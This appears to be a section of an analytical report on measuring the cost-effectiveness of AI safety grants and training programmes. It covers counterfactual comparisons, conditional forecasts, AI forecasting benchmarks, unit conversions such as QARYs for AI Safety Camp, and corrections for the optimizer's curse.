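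Participants presumably differ from applicants who were narrowly rejected, because the programme chose the applicants it thought were better. If it chose well, some of the difference in their careers would have existed without the programme. An organiser can reduce this bias by comparing only applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, or remove it by admitting borderline applicants by lottery. Both methods measure the effect on borderline applicants, not on the strongest ones. That is the more useful estimate for a funder deciding whether to pay for more places, because borderline applicants would fill them.

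Near misses can mislead in other ways:

- Some will join a similar programme instead. The comparison then measures what this programme adds to its rivals, which is the right question for a single grant but understates the value of training programmes as a whole.
- Participants may take jobs that near misses would otherwise have got. If ten jobs exist and graduates take all of them, the programme appears to have created ten careers although the field is no larger.

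An evaluator can't detect this second problem by comparing applicants, and would have to ask employers whether they would otherwise have left the post empty or hired the next candidate.

Funders could use the same method on grants. If another funder paid for 60% of the proposals that a fund narrowly rejected, probably about 60% of the proposals it narrowly accepted would also have found money elsewhere. Counting these cases would replace one of the least documented guesses in the field. The method would work less well for Coefficient Giving, because a rejection from the largest funder may itself discourage other funders.

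### Conditional questions

A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens. For example, an investigator could forecast a 40% chance that an AI company adopts an applicant's testing tool by 2028 if the funder makes the grant, and a 25% chance if it doesn't. The 15-percentage-point difference is the investigator's estimate of the grant's counterfactual effect.

The funder can score only one of the two forecasts for each proposal, because it either makes the grant or it doesn't. But across fifty grants and fifty rejections, it can check whether the accepted projects succeeded about as often as the "if funded" forecasts predicted, and the rejected projects about as often as the "if not funded" forecasts predicted. If both sets are well calibrated, the funder has more reason to trust the differences between them. Those differences still mix the effect of money with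 the funder's skill at choosing, since the rejected projects were probably weaker. The funder could separate the two by deciding a few borderline cases by lottery.

For inputs that offer no usable feedback, conditional questions can tie a belief to an observable event. In an example from the 2023 study, a worried person puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 25% and names an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A funder could, for example, ask grantmakers how much less relevant they would consider a line of research if no AI company had used its methods by 2029.

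By 2030 people will know whether the event in the example happened, but not whether 6.2% was the right answer to it. The benefit is that people commit in advance to what would change their minds, and others can see whether they keep to it. The two sides in the study named mostly different events. The worried group's best questions were about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. An event that changes one grantmaker's ranking may therefore not change another's.

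The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress are also conditional, and a funder could easily misuse them. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, but slowing AI down might not cut the risk to a fifth, because the slow world may differ in other ways. For example, AI may have turned out to be harder to build. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with a narrower aim, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the speed of AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. Their answers can help interpret test results on AI systems that speed up AI research, which is relevant to how soon safety research would come too late.

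Questions about what a panel will later believe need extra care, because a prediction that 20% of experts will consider progress rapid is not a 20% probability that progress will be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed an error in how it presented one such question.

Near-term proxies are the other option for these inputs. FutureSearch's question about costly public action by outsiders is one proxy for relevance. For the chance of harm, a funder could forecast whether an AI company will use a grant's results to make its products more capable. Funders still have to judge how closely each proxy tracks the final goal, and the evidence for that link is no better than the evidence linking researcher-years to the goal.

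### AI forecasters

Language models could cheaply forecast the outcomes of every proposal, including the rejected ones. Metaculus (2026) tested 173 AI systems on 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. On 99 of the questions, it compared a team of the best systems with ten professional forecasters. The AI team's average score was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the test did not show which team was more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03.

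The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, although when the AI team won, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals also finished above every individual AI system. Combining systems helped only up to a point, since the median of all 173 was clearly worse than the median of the best few.

Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, in October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and that models already beat the median member of the public. The highest-scoring of Metaculus's own systems in the spring used GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. Newer models are considerably stronger, and AI may now forecast short-run public events at least as well as the best humans.

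Questions about grants differ from the ones in these tests. A typical question in Metaculus's spring test was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and all the questions in that test resolved within months. Earlier tests in the series included questions about podcast rankings, and ForecastBench includes questions about chess ratings. *AIA Forecaster* argues that good search is probably the most critical part of forecasting, but a web search can't reveal whether a four-person research group is about to lose its director. Open Philanthropy's predictions were often so detailed that only the investigator could score them, after talking to the recipient. An AI forecaster would need the application, the budget and the investigator's notes, and might do well with them.

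FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals are the closest thing to a test on grants, and they run to the end of 2028. Coefficient Giving could get results sooner by using predictions its staff have already scored. It would give a model only the original write-up and compare the model's Brier score with the investigator's. It would have to exclude grants whose results became public before the model's training ended, because the training data might contain the answer. Many of the remaining outcomes are recorded only in the funder's database.

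## What makes two estimates comparable

Two cost-effectiveness estimates can both use accurate data and still not belong in the same ranking, because evaluators may differ on whether to include stipends in a programme's cost or whether to discount later research. The table compares the main methods on six such choices. It also includes Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned.

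| Method | Unit | What counts as cost | Counterfactual | Margin or average | Discounting | Source of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues, AI side | share of humanity's future | a researcher's whole career | each hire enlarges the field | margin | 100-year horizon | the team and an earlier model |
| Center for AI Safety | QARY | staff time, events, prizes, stipends | topics and careers with and without the programme | average at one budget | 20% a year | practitioners and staff |
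| Arb Research | new researcher | organisers' expenses | people who first published after the camp | average | none | career tracking, a survey and Arb's opinion |
| Sempere | ratio to another grant | size of the grant | left to the judges | whole grant | left to the judges | six judges |
| Abramovitch and Chen | quality-adjusted viewer-minute | spending plus unpaid time, minus revenue | none, every minute counts | average | none | the two evaluators |
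| Rethink Priorities, Cross-Cause Fund | weighted score | an extra $1 million to a fund | effect of the extra money | margin, partly from averages | weights for six periods | staff and outside experts |
| S-process | none | size of the grant | left to the evaluators | margin | left to the evaluators | evaluators |

A funder who ranks items within one row can ignore most of these differences, because each method treats its own items roughly the same way. Problems arise when someone compares numbers from different rows, as happened with AI Safety Camp.

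### The camp and the summer course

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small teams, which work on a project with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb looked up 101 participants from three past camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, not counting the camp project. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in related fields, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Arb estimated from this that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, so each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's summary gives the middle of that range, $12,000 to $30,000.

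In the comments, a reader pointed to the Center for AI Safety's models, and another commenter, apparently one of the assessment's authors, then converted Arb's result into QARYs. Assuming that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of quality-adjusted, discounted research, the commenter got 333 QARYs per $1 million and called this similar to the Center's estimate for its summer course, ML Safety Scholars (MLSS). The published estimate for MLSS is 19. The Center's calculation includes intermediate figures of 190 and 270, but those come before adjusting for relevance or discounting.

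Someone pointed out in reply two reasons why 333 was much too high. The Center counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and at a discount rate of 20% a year even an endless career is worth only five years of present work. The commenter accepted both points and suggested a further correction for the years before a new researcher starts.

| Step | Camp, QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Ten full years per new researcher, at $30,000 each | 333 |
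| Discount the ten years at 20% a year, which leaves 4.5 | 149 |
| Assume half become scientists and ignore the rest | 74 |
| Assume research starts three years after the camp | 38 |

The remaining difference is that the Center weights research by topic, which multiplied the MLSS estimate by almost four. The commenter's calculation has no such weight, so it effectively gives every topic a relevance of 1. If the camp's new researchers work on topics with a relevance of 10, the value the Center gives research on trojans, the camp's figure rises from 38 to 380.

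| Cost of a new researcher | Relevance 1 | Relevance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 190 | 1,900 |
| $30,000 | 38 | 380 |
| $60,000 | 19 | 190 |

The camp therefore matches MLSS only if its new researchers are expensive and work on topics of low relevance. Otherwise it looks 2 to 100 times as cost-effective. The commenter's 333 may be about right if the missing relevance weight offsets the missing discounts, but then the camp is nearly twenty times as cost-effective as MLSS. The camp's rank among the other student programmes is unclear, because an estimate of 38 puts it below the student group (140) and an estimate of 380 puts it above the undergraduate stipends (340).

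### Who counts as a new researcher

The comparison still depends on Arb's counterfactual, the share of participants who would not otherwise have joined the field. Arb had three possible values for it. The share is 21% if it counts all 21 people who first published after the camp, and 7.9% if it counts only the 8 who remained after the check on experience. Arb also surveyed participants from every camp, and about a tenth of them replied. Four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the share is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. With a budget of $300,000 and a relevance of 1, the three shares give 79, 30 and 6 QARYs per $1 million, and the lowest would put the camp below MLSS.

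Arb and the Center also credit different kinds of change. Arb counts only people who entered the field because of the camp, and assumes that established researchers gained nothing from it. The Center counts small shifts in everyone's topics. A commenter from MATS objected that much of MATS's effect comes from speeding up people who would have entered anyway, for whom Arb's method would give no credit. At a 20% discount rate, a career that starts a year later is worth 20% less, so speeding up forty people by a year is worth as much as bringing in eight who would not otherwise have entered.

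Some of the camp's alumni later went through MATS. If one of them needed both programmes to become a researcher, the estimate for each programme can correctly count one full researcher, because that person would not have become a researcher without it. A funder deciding whether to close one programme can use that programme's estimate without adjustment, but adding the two estimates together would count the same person twice.

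### What the money has to cover

Arb's cost for the camp is the organisers' budget, which excludes the time of participants and mentors. The Center's cost for MLSS, about $6,000 per student, includes expenses such as stipends. If each camp participant contributed 100 hours worth $20 an hour, the cost per participant would rise from $3,000 to $5,000, and the camp's estimate would fall from 38 to 23, only slightly above the estimate for MLSS. Counting unpaid time made a similar difference to the scores of some video channels.

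Later salaries matter far more when the funder compares the camp with hiring someone directly. With average ability and a relevance of 1, the Center's scientist baseline yields 0.84 QARYs for $500,000, or 1.7 per $1 million, so the camp appears 22 times as cost-effective at 38 per $1 million. But the camp's figure leaves out the new researcher's salary, while the baseline includes the scientist's. Arb estimates that funding a researcher through the Long-Term Future Fund costs about $80,000 a year. If the same funder has to pay that for ten years, and future spending is not discounted, a new researcher costs $830,000 in total and the camp yields 1.4 QARYs per $1 million, slightly less than direct hiring. Arb recognises the issue and says that the later research is effectively free to the funder if a government or company pays for it.

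Arb's calculation also shows that an average can mislead. It divides both the $60,000 and the $300,000 budgets by the same 100 participants and applies the same range of conversion rates to each. Taken literally, this means the extra $240,000 produces no new researchers, though the organisers presumably had a use for it, such as a larger or better camp. The camp could rank near the top of the student programmes on average cost per new researcher but last on the cost of each additional one.

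Estimates for training programmes and videos also differ in discounting, since viewer-minutes are not discounted. If a video's main benefit comes from students who will start research eight years later, applying the Center's discounting divides its value by six.

Estimates also differ because different people made them. Suppose an optimistic evaluator gives grant A 60 researcher-years per $1 million and a sceptical one gives grant B 30. The gap may reflect the evaluators more than the grants, so the funder can ask both to assess a third grant, C. If the optimist gives C 40 and the sceptic gives it 10, then A is worth 1.5 times C and B is worth 3 times C. B therefore ranks above A, provided that each evaluator is optimistic or sceptical to the same degree about every grant.

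### Converting one unit into another

Even after aligning costs, counterfactuals and discounts, a funder needs an exchange rate to compare a new researcher with a viewer-minute. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* is the broadest attempt to collect such rates. Its organiser asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods relative to one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. He kept 50 of 61 responses after discarding those that failed a comprehension check or had other problems. One of the goods was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shares the respondent's values, so the answers could be converted to dollars. The median was $125,000 per researcher, but the answers varied widely, and the organiser warned against treating the results as more than a very rough starting point.

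At that price, a camp that produces researchers for $30,000 each returns about four times its cost, if its researchers are as good as the graduates the respondents had in mind. They may not be, since some camp alumni go on to MATS for more training. A commenter similarly noted that, for MATS itself, $100,000 (the organiser's rounded price) was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. Another replied that respondents had been asked about a typical graduate, while the last person admitted is probably weaker, and that other people had paid for much of the graduate's earlier preparation. Dividing the survey value by the cost of adding one person therefore mixes an average with a marginal figure.

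Exchange rates for videos are harder to use because someone must first specify how much the video is watched. The survey's medians make a good video explainer worth about two researchers. The first big video by the channel AI in Context cost about $160,000, and people have watched it for about 84 million minutes. If respondents had a video with that much watch time in mind, it provided the equivalent of a researcher for $80,000, which is worse than the camp at $30,000. If they were thinking of a video watched for 5 million minutes, and value is proportional to time watched, the AI in Context video was worth 34 researchers at under $5,000 each.

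Medians can also give an exchange rate that most respondents reject. Suppose three people value a video and an academic in researchers, as follows.

| Respondent | Video | Academic | Academic divided by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |

Judging by the two medians, an academic is worth 2.5 videos, yet two of the three people think a video is worth twice as much as an academic. Anyone analysing such a survey should calculate each person's ratio before taking the median.

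Each conversion also adds error. If an exchange rate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10 of the truth, the product of two such independent rates has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 26. According to QURI, using a single unit for everything makes most estimates extremely uncertain, while using many units requires a long set of rules about which to use where. A reasonable compromise is to rank each group of similar grants in its own unit and convert between units only when deciding how much money each group should get.

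### Inputs that two grants share

Ranking similar grants together also removes a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose two grants support research on the same topic. Let *R* be the value of a year of good research on that topic, and *q* the number of such years that a grant buys. Then

value of A / value of B = (*R* × *q*ᴬ) / (*R* × *q*ᴮ) = *q*ᴬ / *q*ᴮ.

*R* cancels out of the ratio, however uncertain it is. Suppose the quantities are lognormal, *R* has a 90% interval from a tenth of its median to ten times its median, and each *q* has one from half its median to twice its median. The value of each grant is then uncertain by a factor of 11 in either direction, but the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of only 2.7. If the median *q* for A is twice the median for B, there is an 88% chance that A is the better grant. An analyst who treated the two values as independent would put that chance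 at 63%, and might pay for more investigation that the decision doesn't need.

An input cancels only when it multiplies the whole value of both grants. It doesn't cancel between the camp and a policy group, because their benefits depend on different things, or when each grant also does harm that doesn't depend on *R*. For example, if A is worth 20*R* − 10 and B is worth 12*R* − 4, A is better when *R* is 1 (10 versus 8), but B is better when *R* is 0.5 (2 versus 0).

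### The highest of several noisy estimates

If a funder puts fifty estimates on the same basis and picks the grant with the highest one, that estimate is probably too high, even if the evaluators had no bias. Every estimate contains some error, and a grant is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

*Optimizer's curse* reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates are conveniently measured in orders of magnitude (log10 units). If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the best-looking of three equally good grants will typically look about seven times as good as it is.

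The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, says the problem is excessive optimism about the chosen option, not a bad choice. That is true if all the estimates are equally reliable, because the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the funder will also choose badly. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised this concern about comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, whose short-term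 benefits are much better known.

A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, shows how badly a funder can choose when some estimates have larger errors than others. It compares 15 well-studied charities with 15 speculative ones. Both groups' true effects come from the same distribution, but the errors in the speculative charities' estimates are four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and in most runs it was the wrong choice. A funder who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate. Replacing the calculation with a gut feeling doesn't help, titotal adds, because gut feelings contain errors too.

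### The correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for how good such grants usually are. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, applies the same method to charity. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions,

adjusted estimate = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²),

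where *m* and *τ* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *x* is the original estimate and *s* is the standard deviation of its error. The last factor is the share of the gap between prior and estimate that survives. If *s* is three times *τ*, only a tenth survives.

Suppose a funder measures benefit in QARYs per $1 million on a log10 scale. Its prior has a mean of 2 (100 QARYs) and a standard deviation of 0.5. A speculative grant has an estimate of 4 with an error of 1.5, and a well-studied grant has an estimate of 2.5 with an error of 0.3.

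| | Speculative grant | Well-studied grant |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 4 (10,000 QARYs) | 2.5 (316 QARYs) |
| Share of the gap that survives | 0.25 / 2.5 = 10% | 0.25 / 0.34 = 74% |
| Adjusted estimate | 2 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 | 2 + 0.5 × 0.735 = 2.37 |
| Adjusted median | 158 QARYs | 233 QARYs |
| Adjusted mean | 288 QARYs | 278 QARYs |

The speculative grant's initial estimate was 32 times higher than the well-studied grant's, but its adjusted estimate is lower in log10 units. The means, which are needed to compare expected benefit, are almost equal because the speculative grant keeps a longer upper tail. A funder could reasonably pick either grant, but could not reasonably treat the speculative one as 32 times better. If a second, independent estimate of the speculative grant also came to 4, its adjusted figure would rise from 2.2 to 2.36, almost exactly equal to the well-studied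 grant's.

Errors that all the grants share don't affect how they rank, so the correction should use only the part of the error that differs between grants. A funder who includes the shared part will shrink the estimates too much.

### Whether the prior is just another guess

The corrected estimate depends heavily on the prior. One objection is that nobody knows the right prior for AI safety grants, so the correction replaces one guess with another.

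| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Speculative grant, median QARYs | Well-studied grant, median QARYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 113 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 158 | 233 |
| 2 | 1 | 412 | 288 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 127 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1,259 | 429 |

With a prior mean of 2, the well-studied grant has the higher median only if the prior's standard deviation is below about 0.8. That means believing that 90% of grants lie within a factor of 20 of the typical one, which two grantmakers could well dispute. A commenter on Karnofsky's post found the same sensitivity in global health. Starting from an estimate of $100 per life saved, the commenter calculated that a typical charity of that kind would cost $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of such charities span four orders of magnitude, and $260 if they span one.

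The shape of the prior matters too. In another comment, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates should shrink towards a prior but denied that a normal or lognormal one suits every case. If a few safety grants are thousands of times as good as the rest, a normal prior in log10 units will shrink the estimates for those grants too far. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues more broadly that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic and that precise probabilities cannot capture every kind of uncertainty.

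These are good reasons to distrust any single corrected number, but leaving out the prior still involves a guess. Taking an estimate at face value gives the same answer as using a prior with an enormous standard deviation, under which a grant a million times better than usual is hardly surprising, and few grantmakers believe that. Karnofsky accepts that a formal prior is usually too hard to justify, and prefers an openly stated intuition to a formula that leaves out most of what the evaluator knows. A funder can also run the correction with several priors, as in the table. If the order stays the same, the funder can decide without settling which prior is right.

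The list of estimates itself provides some evidence about the prior. The spread of the estimates combines real differences with errors, so

variance of the estimates = *τ*² + *s*².

The Center for AI Safety's ranking includes seven real programmes, from the NeurIPS social at 29,000 QARYs per $1 million to the Atlas Fellowship at 4.7. The log10 figures have a mean of 2.46 and a variance of 1.64. If each has an independent error of one order of magnitude, then *s*² = 1 and *τ*² = 0.64, and 39% of each gap on the log scale remains. The social's estimate falls to about 1,700, Atlas's rises to about 58, and the ratio between them falls from about 6,000 to 30. The order stays the same because the assumed errors are equal. With errors of half an order of magnitude, the ratio would still be about 1,600. The seven programmes are a small and unrepresentative sample, chosen by the Center, but a funder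 who does this calculation must at least state how large the errors are.

Evaluators rarely correct for the optimizer's curse. According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit correction and believes that close scrutiny of its top charities already reduces the effect. GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A full correction on top of such an adjustment would penalise the same weakness twice. titotal found no discussion of the curse in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, although that model compares causes whose estimates differ greatly in reliability.
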